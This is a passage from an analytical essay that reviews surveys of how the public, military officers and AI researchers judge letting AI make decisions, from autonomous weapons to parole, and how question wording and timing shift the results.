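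Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets all attend an American academy, 72% are men, and they chose a military career. They also took part three years later than the public, after ChatGPT had given many people their first experience of an AI system whose wrong answers sound confident.

The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Kahn and colleagues put it at about 45% of rounds in both groups, but this figure looks much too high. Four of the nine versions of a round involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each should have had about 524 such rounds:

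$$236 \times 5 \times \tfrac{4}{9} \approx 524.$$

The percentages for the cadets come from 516 rounds, nearly the same number. The total must therefore include rounds in which the advice confirmed a cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start had nothing to change, but she apparently counts as having rejected good advice. The figures for automation bias don't have this problem, because they count only switches to a wrong answer.

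The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but it made hardly any difference whether the adviser was a machine or a person. Neither factor had a clear effect on the public's answers. Like the senior officers who trusted precise systems more, the cadets seem to have judged an adviser mainly by how well it was likely to work.

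The cadets' results are mildly reassuring for people who want a human to make the final decision on lethal force. But the typical cadet finished in 12 minutes, and the temptation to agree with the machine is probably strongest after someone has already approved many targets in a shift.

### What AI researchers have said about weapons

The most direct survey of AI researchers on this subject dates from 2019. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed AI researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. They were less opposed to work on other military uses, particularly logistics.

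The question was about what their colleagues should work on, not what armies should be allowed to use. A researcher might think that her country needs autonomous weapons but prefer that somebody else build them.

In 2015, thousands of people, many of them AI and robotics researchers, had already signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The proposed ban did not rule out the kind of defence system in the nine-country survey. Letters like this show that a cause has many supporters in a field, but not what share of the field agrees, because people who disagree don't sign.

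Some people in the industry did extend their opposition from autonomous weapons to other military AI. In 2018, several thousand Google employees protested against Project Maven, the Pentagon programme after which the Maven Smart System is named. Google was helping to analyse drone footage, which resembles the use Americans rated highest in the 2026 survey. The company decided not to renew the contract. The protesters were a self-selected minority of its staff.

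By 2026, the AI company Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over the limits it wanted to put on military uses of its systems, as Jungherr and colleagues recount. The company's position doesn't show what its researchers think. The German experts, who were asked after the 2019 survey, disliked the idea of AI that decides about our death, but that scenario wasn't specifically about weapons.

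### The same order, on different scales

Comparing how the groups rank different uses is safer than comparing how much they support any one use. A ranking compares a group's answers only with each other, so it matters less that one team asked about appropriateness and another about trust. The public rated autonomous killing lowest of six uses in all nine countries. Officers trusted a system less when it was fully autonomous, particularly if it carried out strikes. Researchers objected more to work on autonomous weapons than to work on logistics. The American local officials surveyed in 2020 also preferred surveillance of military targets to the use of military force, although neither question specified how much the machine would decide.

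The American public's rating of the autonomous defence system and the officers' rating of fully autonomous technology are not directly comparable, although they are close when converted to a scale from 0 to 1 (0.55 and 0.59). The public judged whether one weapon was appropriate, while the officers rated their trust in a mixture of technologies, some of which only gathered intelligence or relayed messages. The two figures could be this close even if the groups disagreed about every particular weapon.

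The researchers seem far more hostile than officials or the public. Some of that gap is probably real, but the researchers answered in 2019, before the wars in Ukraine and Iran made military AI familiar, and their question was about their own profession. Researchers surveyed today might be more accepting because other countries now have such weapons, or less accepting because they have seen what the weapons do.

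There is better evidence that researchers and the public differ in how much they trust the armed forces. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues found that researchers had little trust in national militaries to shape AI in the public interest. In a survey of the American public a year earlier, *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe found that people trusted the US military to develop AI about as much as they trusted university researchers. The samples and wording weren't identical, but the contrast is large. It could explain part of the disagreement over weapons, because a promise that a commander will stay in control reassures only people who trust the commander.

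## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Changing a few words in a question can turn a small minority in favour of letting a machine decide into a majority. Wording about mistakes has the largest known effect. People who don't know how often a machine makes mistakes assume it makes more than a person, and many change their answer when they learn that it doesn't.

Survey experiments measure the effect of wording by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question. Because the groups differ only by chance, any large difference in their answers almost certainly comes from the wording. These experiments are fairly rare. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, of which nearly 60% used ordinary surveys and 12.4% used survey experiments.

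### The error rate people assume

For *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 American adults in June 2022 to imagine a United Nations force fighting insurgents in Nigeria. The commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and has two drones to choose from. A human pilot picks the target for one, and a computer program picks it for the other. The researchers randomly varied what they told people about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

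When they said nothing about the risk, 7% preferred the autonomous drone. They reported the effect of the other versions as odds ratios. The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who don't, so 7% is odds of 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. Saying that the risk was the same for both drones roughly doubled the odds:

$$0.075 \times 2.011 \approx 0.151, \qquad \frac{0.151}{1 + 0.151} \approx 13\%.$$

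The same arithmetic gives approximate shares for the other two versions.

| Stated risk of hitting civilians | Odds compared with the row above | Prefer the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | × 2.0 | about 13% |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | × 10.2 | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | × 1.2 | about 66% |

The jump from 13% to 61% is far too large to be chance. But the rise from 7% to 13% is no longer statistically significant when the researchers weight the sample to match the population, and the rise from 61% to 66% could easily be chance.

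Rosendorf and colleagues asked another 300 people to estimate each drone's risk of hitting the wrong target. The average estimate was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. So most people who are told nothing about the risk compare the two drones believing that the autonomous one is more likely to kill civilians.

About 87% of people still chose the pilot when the risks were equal. If they had preferred the pilot only because they expected fewer mistakes, they should have split about evenly. This suggests a slightly different explanation from the one Rosendorf and colleagues lean towards, which is that the aversion is mostly a belief about errors. Yet about half of the sample then gave up their preference for a modest reduction in risk, so the preference for a human seems to be very common but, for most people, quite weak.

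### Responsibility and dignity

Two other common objections to autonomous weapons are that nobody is held responsible for their mistakes and that being killed by a machine's decision is undignified. Rosendorf and colleagues found much less evidence that either objection affects the choice of drone.

One survey tested the objection about responsibility by telling one group that the risks were equal and that officers in the chain of command would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians. This group was about as likely to choose the autonomous drone as people told only that the risks were equal. A larger follow-up survey gave the same result. In it, the 57% who thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone were no less likely to choose it than everyone else.

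This is surprising, given how many Americans told Gallup that a clinician's involvement would make them more comfortable with medical AI. But people who ask for a responsible human may mainly want someone who can prevent the mistake, as a clinician checking a diagnosis can and an officer who takes the blame afterwards can't. Or respondents may have doubted that the officers would be punished, in which case a more convincing promise could still work.

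The evidence on dignity is weaker because it isn't experimental. A month after the main survey, the team asked 836 of the same people how far they agreed with three statements, and combined the answers into a score for concern about dignity. People with higher scores were less likely to choose the autonomous drone. However, one of the statements, "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans", is itself very nearly an objection to autonomous weapons, so part of the link is built into the measure.

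Even this link weakened among people who had read that the autonomous drone made fewer mistakes. In the larger follow-up, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two kinds of death, though 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill. So some people object on principle, but few of them seem to object because of dignity.

### Rating a machine or choosing between a machine and a person

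*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) tested similar ideas in civilian life, including parole. About 240 people from the United States and Canada read about how parole works. Half rated how acceptable it was for a supercomputer called CompNet to make parole decisions, and the other half rated the same for a state committee. On a scale from 1 to 5, the committee averaged 3.42 and CompNet 1.80.

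The descriptions probably account for some of that gap. Participants read that the committee included legal and mental health experts and representatives of the community. They read that government agencies used CompNet for "calculations, estimates, and decision-making", but not that it had any information about prisoners. They also read that the emotional testimony of victims matters in parole decisions, which favors the committee over a computer. A description of software that had learned from thousands of past cases would have been just as fair and would probably have scored higher.

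Loaded wording doesn't always change the answer much. In another of their experiments, about a drone strike that killed four children, Bigman and Gray described the computer as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and the human officer as having plenty. The officer scored 1.28 points higher. When they repeated the experiment without those phrases, the gap was still 1.12 points. The phrases made little difference because people already assume that computers feel nothing.

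People preferred the officer by a wide margin even when the strike killed its target and injured only a few civilians, though they rated both the officer and the computer higher in that case.

The most useful of these experiments for survey writers is about a child with a damaged spine. An operation could cure him or kill him, his parents can't be reached, and either a doctor or a computer must decide whether to operate. Bigman and Gray varied how often each had made successful decisions and asked about the case in two ways.

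Some people had to choose between a doctor and a computer. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the computer.

Other people rated only a doctor or only a computer. They learned that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, and that the one they were rating succeeded either 75% or 95% of the time. This time the success rate had no clear effect. A computer with a 95% success rate received an average rating of 2.63 out of 5, while a doctor with a 75% success rate received 2.94.

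All of these people saw the doctors' average and could have made the comparison, but apparently it mattered to them only when they had to choose. Pollsters who ask whether software should be allowed to make some decision will therefore tend to miss how much people care about accuracy, even if they state the accuracy in the question.

Each way of asking suits a different situation. A legislature choosing between a parole board and a program faces a direct comparison, so the 72% is a better guide to how voters might judge its choice. But a prisoner turned down by the program sees only the program, and if the public reacts to individual cases like this in the news, separate ratings may predict its anger better.

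Answers could also depend on whether the machine gives reasons and what those reasons are. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people considered 18 moral dilemmas, and an AI system that gave reasons for its advice swayed them about as much as social pressure from other people did. Advice without reasons swayed them less. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies with 2,604 people, who were especially wary of a utilitarian AI adviser, one that judged actions by their overall consequences. Pollsters rarely mention how a parole program would weigh a prisoner's freedom against public safety, so respondents have to guess that as well.

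### Leaving out the middle

When people can choose only between a doctor and a computer, almost everyone who wants a human involved has to choose the doctor alone. For the story about the injured child, Bigman and Gray gave 100 people a third option, in which the doctor decides after hearing the computer's recommendation. Of the 100, 64 chose this option, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 4 wanted the computer to decide.

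When people had to choose between a doctor and an AI with equal success rates, 93% chose the doctor. In a separate study, about two in three people wanted the doctor to use AI. Someone who saw only the first result could wrongly conclude that nearly everyone rejects AI in this decision. Because the results come from different studies, one of them very small, the exact size of the difference means little, but the difference is large enough to be real.

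A middle option won't always be so popular. For parole, only about a quarter of the Rutgers respondents wanted AI to assist without making the final decision. Bigman and Gray's third option still left the decision to a human. They didn't offer a computer that decides unless the doctor overrules it, so we can't tell from their results how many people would accept one.

The same problem arose in the Moral Machine, a huge online experiment about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. It seemed to show that people want cars to sacrifice men, the old and the poor before women, the young and the rich. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) argues that the format produced this result, because every user had to choose one group or the other. In the paper's own studies, people could also say that the car should treat everyone equally, and most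 did.

The Moral Machine's researchers replied that the two methods measure different things. Their users chose between pairs of accidents that could differ in nine ways at once, whereas Bigman and Gray asked separate questions about general policy. That is true, and someone can sincerely support equal treatment as a policy and still save the child in a particular crash. But a government that writes rules for cars is choosing a policy, so a survey meant to inform those rules should offer equal treatment as an option.

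### Who uses the system, and on whom

Horowitz and Kahn found in 2020 that American local officials were 47 points more favourable to surveillance of criminal suspects than to surveillance of everyone. A question about "AI surveillance" that doesn't specify the target could get either level of support.

Mentioning a rival also changes people's answers. Horowitz and colleagues report that in a 2018 survey by Brookings, an American think tank, 30% of people supported developing AI for warfare, but 45% did if adversaries were developing it. That is a big effect for one clause, and politicians who want a weapon will usually mention that rivals are developing it.

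Who the enemy is seems to matter less. Most experiments on autonomous weapons asked Americans to imagine attacks on terrorists, which might have made people more willing to accept almost any weapon. For *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf and three colleagues therefore ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk had a similar effect in all four countries, while the type of enemy had no significant effect. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries in every version of the scenario.

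This makes the American results on error rates more convincing, since they don't depend on one country or on a hated enemy. But wording doesn't explain all the differences in support, because Chinese respondents were more supportive after reading the same descriptions.

### Whether any question is neutral

One way to try to avoid these effects is to tell people as little as possible. Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist, did this in a national survey for *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). She asked people how they felt about the weapons and let them explain in their own words. About 55% were opposed.

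In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) then put a version of her question to a less representative sample, of whom 48% were opposed, 38% in favour and 15% unsure. Support was substantially higher among other respondents, whom he told that the weapons would protect American soldiers or would work better than the alternatives. He concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience.

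Carpenter argued in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, that Horowitz had asked leading questions. She said he told people about the robots' possible advantages but never that robots might malfunction or slaughter civilians, so his questions could only shift opinion in the robots' favor. She pointed to research by Sarah Kreps, who found that polls had inflated support for drone strikes by assuming the strikes were legal and effective. Support fell when the questions dropped those assumptions, and fell further when they mentioned civilian casualties.

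In his reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz pointed out that some of his respondents had read that autonomous weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He accepted that none had read that they were less effective, and explained that the public was already opposed, so he wanted to see what might change people's minds. He also argued that a question asked without context is biased too, because a pacifist who opposes autonomous weapons simply because they are weapons will be counted as opposing autonomy.

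Rosendorf and colleagues' results support Horowitz on the bare question. People who are given no error rate assume one, and on average it is much worse for the machine. But the experiment has the fault Carpenter complained about, because the researchers never told participants that the autonomous drone made more mistakes than the piloted one, which might well be true of current weapons. Since most people already assume this, the warning might not lower support much below 7%, but the experiment didn't test that.

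Carpenter also argued that support for a weapon because it protects one's own soldiers shouldn't count as public conscience, which she thinks is about moral beliefs and not national interest. That may justify discounting some of the rise in support in Horowitz's experiment. Her objection doesn't apply to the later experiment, because people there switched to the autonomous drone when it was less likely to hit civilians, and Carpenter herself calls the protection of civilians a moral argument.

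### What the words bring to mind

Pollsters also have to decide what to call the machine. In a 2018 poll for a campaign to ban autonomous weapons, published as Ipsos (2019), 61% of adults across 26 countries opposed "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and 22% supported them. When Jungherr and colleagues used the same polling company in 2026, respondents in eight of nine countries rated an autonomous defence system, on average, as more appropriate than inappropriate.

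The name may explain part of the gap, since "lethal" and "weapons" suggest something that hunts people, while a defence system sounds like something that stops an attack. But the countries were different, and opinion may have changed in the years between. Nobody has shown how much of the gap the name explains, because these were separate surveys and not two versions of one. The word "AI" can also bring different things to mind in civilian surveys. One respondent may think of a chatbot and another of the Terminator, so the Swiss researchers told people what kind of software to picture.

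### Leaving out "not sure"

A pollster who offers "don't know" will find less support for every other answer, and the effect differs between groups. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of AI researchers included a question on whether companies should need explicit permission from creators before training AI on their work. Among university researchers, 47% said yes, compared with 37% of the British public in an earlier poll. It looks as if the researchers are stricter. But 25% of the public answered "don't know", as did only 5% of the researchers, as O'Donovan and colleagues point out. Among people who gave an opinion, the shares are

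$$\frac{37}{100-25} \approx 49\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{47}{100-5} \approx 49\%,$$

so the ten-point gap disappears. (This assumes that university researchers were unsure as often as the other researchers in the survey.)

Leaving out people who are unsure can also mislead. In Carpenter's survey, people who said they weren't sure about autonomous weapons tended to favour caution in their explanations, so removing them makes the public look less cautious than it is. Forcing people to choose is no better. Rosendorf and colleagues let people answer that they wanted neither drone, but then made them pick one. The 61% who chose the autonomous drone therefore include some who would have preferred no strike.

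### AI researchers and their forecasts

Wording affects even experts' answers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked in two ways when machines would be able to do all human work. They asked some researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks, but not until 2116 for occupations.

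An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. The date given for occupations therefore shouldn't be later than the date for tasks, let alone 69 years later. One possible reason for the gap is that people asked about occupations had to think about particular jobs first, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. It is harder to imagine machines replacing a surgeon than doing "every task".

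Both questions excluded any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a jury member. The forecasts are therefore only about ability, and don't show when, or whether, researchers think machines should sit on juries.

Wording had a similar effect on questions about disaster. Some researchers estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently powerless, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the probability that this would happen because humans couldn't control AI, and their median was 10%. Fewer people answered the narrower question, so some of the difference may be chance. But the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, and people often judge that it is when its description adds a plausible cause.

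O'Donovan and colleagues think the design of these questions undermines the survey's findings. They argue that the survey treats researchers as experts on the future, that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk, and that asking for a probability of extinction stops researchers from describing risk in other ways. When they asked researchers an open question about what worried them most, only 3% named existential risk.

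Katja Grace had already published a defence of the survey's methods in 2024. The paper itself acknowledges that AI researchers have no known special skill at forecasting, and presents their answers as one piece of evidence about the future, not a reliable guide to it.

O'Donovan and colleagues are right that a question about extinction prompts researchers to consider it. Their claim that such questions reveal little about the diversity of researchers' views is less convincing, since the answers range from zero to very high probabilities. The open question could understate concern about extinction because it allowed only one worry, so its 3% is compatible with a median estimate of 5%.

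Grace and colleagues also deserve some credit for revealing the gap between 2047 and 2116, which they found by randomly assigning different wordings. If they had asked only about tasks or only about occupations, the survey would have produced a single date and looked more reliable.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable, but deliberately left the term undefined. They found that 51% agreed, and warn that the answers depend on what each researcher takes the term to mean.

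### Answers that survive rewording

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), the research and data site Our World in Data compared five surveys that asked different questions. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five, which is good evidence that wording alone doesn't create Americans' unease. But this finding is about AI in general, and people who dislike it can still want AI to read their medical scans.

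Few people choose to let a machine act alone unless they have a reason to think it is better than a person. The share who chose this was 4% for the operation on the injured child, 7% for the drone, fewer than one in ten for the five decisions in the Rutgers survey, and 5% for insurance claims in Pew's. The results are similar even though the surveys covered different decisions over eight years and used different methods.

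Some people still choose a human when the machine is clearly better. About 34% chose the piloted drone even when it was much more likely to hit civilians, and 28% chose the doctor even when the computer was right far more often. Some of them probably didn't believe the numbers, which would be reasonable in an online survey about an imaginary machine. The rest may think that a machine shouldn't make the decision. If so, people who firmly object are a substantial minority, but far fewer than the 87% or 93% who choose a human when the two are equally good.

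### Two fair questions about parole

Suppose a pollster wants to know whether the public would accept AI in parole decisions. Here is a short question with no loaded words:

> A state is considering a plan to have an AI system decide which prisoners to release on parole. Do you support or oppose this plan?

And here is a longer one, with invented figures:

> A parole board now decides which prisoners to release. Of every 100 people it releases, 30 commit another crime within three years. Tests suggest that if an AI system made the decisions, the number would be 25. Who should decide: the board alone, the board with advice from the AI system, the AI system with the board able to overrule it, the AI system alone, or are you not sure?

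For the short question, support would probably be around 10% to 15%. Fewer than one in ten of the Rutgers respondents would let AI make the final decision on parole, and CompNet's rating was very low. A few people who want AI to advise the board might say they support the plan because it is the closest option to what they want, but most would oppose it.

With the longer question, perhaps a third would choose the board alone. About the same share wanted only a doctor when they could have a doctor with advice, and about the same share stuck with a human despite worse results. This would be a considerable drop from the roughly half who wanted no AI in parole in the Rutgers survey, which gave no error rates. The board with advice would probably be the most popular answer, at around 40%. The AI system alone would stay below 10%, because people impressed by its record could let it decide and still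 keep the board as a safeguard.

If these predictions are right, one newspaper could report that the public overwhelmingly rejects AI in parole decisions and another that most people want it, and both would be accurate.

The longer question gives people more information, but its figures are hard to get right. A state can count how many released prisoners commit another crime, but not how many of those it kept in prison would have committed none, so the board's record leaves out its mistaken refusals. The figure for the AI system is even less certain, because the system would release some of the people whom the board refused. Nobody knows what those people would have done, so a respondent has reason to distrust the 25.

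The two questions also differ in several ways at once, so comparing them wouldn't show which change mattered. A pollster could find out by separately varying whether the question includes the error rates, the middle options and "not sure", which makes $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ versions. Each feature would appear in half the versions, so a sample of 1,000 people would give two groups of 500 to compare on each feature. That is enough to detect a difference of about six points, which is small compared with most of the effects in these experiments.

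## Which differences last over time, with use and with information

Even a clear answer to a well-worded question can be out of date within a year. American Democrats and Republicans swapped places on confidence in AI between late 2024 and August 2026. The public's reluctance to let AI decide alone has changed much less.

A difference in opinion is more likely to last if it recurs when pollsters repeat the question, appears in other countries, and remains among people who know or use AI more. A difference that disappears when the question is repeated may have come from that month's news, one that appears in only one country may come from local politics, and one that experienced users don't share probably comes from unfamiliarity with AI.

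### Seventeen months in Switzerland

The most useful repeated survey on who should decide is from Switzerland. Baumann and colleagues asked adults there about seven decisions: releasing a prisoner, choosing job applicants to interview, granting a loan, setting an insurance premium, diagnosing a patient, ending a patient's therapy and spotting fake news. They surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 1,488 in July and August 2023, after it did.

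| Best way to decide, average of seven decisions | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| AI-assisted human decision | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| AI decision with human oversight | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI only | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The rise in "human only" and the fall in "AI decision with human oversight" are too large to be chance. The small drop in "AI only", the least popular answer, could easily be chance. The share who wanted a person to make the decision, with or without advice (the top two rows combined), rose from 60% to 66%.

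Strong opposition grew slightly more than opposition overall. The share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 24% to 30%, while the share of all answers on the unacceptable side rose from 47% to 52%.

In 2023, people found it clearly less acceptable for AI to make four of the seven decisions, according to the caption of the paper's main chart, or five, according to the text. Four is the safer figure, because people wanted clearly more human control over five decisions, and the text may give that number by mistake. For all seven decisions, fewer people called AI "definitely acceptable".

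These are some of the results for particular decisions:

| Decision | Measure | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Human control, from 1 (AI only) to 4 (human only) | 2.55 | 2.81 |
| Insurance premiums | Human control, same scale | 2.33 | 2.58 |
| Diagnosis, women's answers | Acceptability, from 1 to 5 | 2.57 | 2.32 |
| Diagnosis, men's answers | Acceptability, same scale | 2.94 | 2.80 |
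| Ending therapy, women's answers | Acceptability, same scale | 2.13 | 1.83 |
| Ending therapy, men's answers | Acceptability, same scale | 2.20 | 2.07 |
| Hiring | Chose AI decision with human oversight | 17.7% | 20.1% |

Hiring was the only decision for which AI with human oversight became more popular, and the rise is small enough to be chance.

Baumann and colleagues stress the growing doubts about the gravest decisions, but the demand for human control grew faster for loans and insurance. Converting the four answers to the same scale from 1 to 4, and leaving out "don't know", gives an average for all seven decisions in 2022 of

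$$\frac{1 \times 7.90 + 2 \times 29.98 + 3 \times 42.08 + 4 \times 18.04}{98.00} \approx 2.72.$$

The same calculation for 2023 gives 2.86, a rise of 0.14. Loans and insurance rose by about 0.25 each, so the other five decisions must have risen by only about 0.10 on average. People had been fairly relaxed about AI in finance, so those scores had more room to rise.

The ranking of the decisions changed little. Prisoner release, ending therapy and hiring were the least acceptable in both years. By 2023, about 40% of respondents wanted only a person to make such decisions. Baumann and colleagues include diagnosis among these decisions, but its figure must be lower, because it was only 31% among people with the least education, who favored human control most.

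### Surveys with more than two dates

The Swiss team has data from only two dates, so it can't tell a lasting change from a temporary one. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. A reader with only two of these figures could have concluded that people were warming to AI, from 2023 and 2025, or that their views had not changed, from 2023 and 2026.

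By contrast, when Pew Research Center asked whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI in daily life, the share who were more concerned rose from 37% in November 2021 to 51% in August 2024, and the rise has held so far. The average answer does not show this change. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026), a statistics paper that reuses Pew's data, gives an average of 2.27 for both months.

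The average hides the rise because of how the answers are numbered. It matches Pew's published percentages if 1 means more excited, 2 means more concerned and 3 means equally excited and concerned:

$$1 \times 0.18 + 2 \times 0.37 + 3 \times 0.45 = 2.27 \quad\text{(2021)}$$

$$1 \times 0.11 + 2 \times 0.51 + 3 \times 0.38 = 2.27 \quad\text{(2024)}$$

People left both "more excited" and "equally" for "more concerned", which has the middle number, so the average stayed still.

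In Britain, concern about six uses of AI rose between 2022/23 and late 2024, while views of their benefits were mostly stable. *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025) surveyed 3,513 people from a randomly recruited panel and repeated questions from the earlier survey. The benefits outweighed the concerns for five of the six uses in the earlier survey, but for only three in the later one: assessing cancer risk, facial recognition by police and predicting whether someone will repay a loan.

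Concern about software that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits rose from 44% to 59%. Only 18% of people had heard of this use, so few can have been reacting to their own experience of it. People may have been applying what they had heard about AI in general to a decision that frightens them.

In the same survey, the share of people who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72%. 65% said the same of procedures for appealing against AI decisions.

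Opinion in Germany has moved in a similar direction more recently. Marcinkowski, Keller and colleagues surveyed 1,647 people in January 2026, in the third of four planned rounds, and found growing reservations about AI in state security and political decisions. Respondents' ratings of their own knowledge of AI hadn't changed.

All these surveys compare different groups of people, so they don't show how firmly any one person holds a view. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides better evidence, because 1,241 members of a randomly recruited American panel answered both of its surveys, one in February and March 2026 and the other in June and July. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%, but the correlation between people's first and second answers was only 0.64. Quite a few people must have changed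 their answers in opposite directions, or picked one without much thought.

On a concrete issue, the same panel did change its mind. Its opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61% in four months, so the other answers didn't stay steady just because the survey couldn't detect a change.

### Officials and researchers asked twice

Hatz and colleagues asked American local officials the same questions in 2022 and 2023. In the second survey, officials wanted more regulation and were more pessimistic about the long run. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effect up to the year 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. A year later, the figures were 22% and 55%. Over the same period, the gap between Democratic and Republican officials on whether to regulate AI fell from 32 points to 16, because support rose more among Republicans.

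No survey seems to have asked AI researchers twice how much machines should be allowed to decide, so nobody knows whether ChatGPT made them more cautious, as it apparently did the Swiss public, or less. Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey did repeat forecasting questions from the year before, and the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

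### Groups that changed places

In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, according to Rutgers. By August 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. Confidence among all adults was 46% both times, so the total does not show this reversal.

That total is also below the midpoint between the parties in both years, so people who belong to neither party must have been less confident than members of either. Newspaper accounts of a partisan divide will tend to leave this out.

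A likely reason for the swap is that the presidency went from a Democrat to a Republican in January 2025. Whether AI will "act in the public interest" depends heavily on who controls it, so the answers many people gave may partly reflect their views of the government and the companies close to it. If so, the next change of president could reverse the gap again.

The Rutgers sample came from an online panel with quotas, but surveys with better samples suggest the same pattern. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats since 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In a June 2025 survey, however, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's 2026 surveys, Democrats were slightly more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm the country.

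Most people in both parties want AI regulated, but the gap between the parties depends on the question. In August 2026, Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. The gap was much wider in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that summer, in which 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The wider gap may partly reflect people's views of the Republican administration, since that question was about the government's record.

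Differences by age have been no more stable than differences by party. In 2023, Gallup found that 30% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 40% of all adults. In 2026, the figures were 47% and 39%. In the Swiss data, people aged 40 to 64 were clearly less accepting of AI than people under 40 in early 2022, by about 0.2 points on the five-point scale. Seventeen months later, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

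Young people in the United States have become gloomier about AI than their elders. This makes it hard to believe, at least there, that resistance to AI will fade as younger people replace older ones, though that was once a reasonable expectation.

### The same decisions in two countries

The 2023 Swiss survey and the 2026 Rutgers survey have three decisions in common: hiring, loans and the release of prisoners. The Swiss figures here are approximate, and the Rutgers survey reports a single range for all five of its decisions.

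| Decision | Switzerland, 2023: human only | United States, 2026: no AI at all |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing prisoners | about 40% | 45% to 54% |
| Hiring | about 40% | 45% to 54% |
| Loans | probably 15% to 25% | 45% to 54% |

The estimate for Swiss loans is based on the average share choosing "human only" across all seven decisions, which was 25.5%. If about 40% chose it for each of the three least acceptable decisions, the other four must have averaged about 15%. The share for loans was probably somewhat higher than that, because demand for human control over loans was close to the average for all seven decisions.

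Very few people in the United States or Switzerland wanted AI to decide alone. In the United States, fewer than one in ten did for each decision. In Switzerland, the average was 6.7%, with a low of about 3% for ending therapy. The two countries seem to differ on whether AI should help, mostly with decisions about loans.

Some of that gap may reflect the surveys' timing and wording rather than differences between the two countries. The Swiss answered three years earlier. Their hiring question covered only whom to invite for an interview, a smaller decision than whom to hire. Their loan question said the decision would be based on the applicant's credit history, which banks have used software to assess for decades. The American question said only that AI might decide on a loan, so some respondents could have imagined it searching their messages.

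A comparison within Switzerland is cleaner, because German and French speakers answered the same questionnaire in the same weeks. In early 2022, 28% of German speakers and 30% of French speakers chose "human only" for decisions about ending therapy. By mid-2023, the figures were 32% and 56%. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the two groups diverged because German- and French-language news media covered AI differently, but they didn't test this. Since the gap opened in a year and a half within one small country, it would be a mistake to attribute differences of this kind to deep-rooted culture. The Swiss-American gap over loans may be no more permanent.

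The researchers' greater optimism about benefits has held up better. Three teams using different questions found it in the United States, Britain and Germany.

### Whether knowing more brings the public round

People who build AI sometimes say that the public would share their view if it understood the technology. There is some support for this. In Switzerland, people with university degrees were more willing to accept AI decisions than people with only basic schooling or an apprenticeship, and the gap between them grew. These are the gaps on the five-point scale:

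| Decision | Gap in early 2022 | Gap in mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Insurance premiums | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Releasing prisoners | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Hiring | 0.26 | 0.24 |

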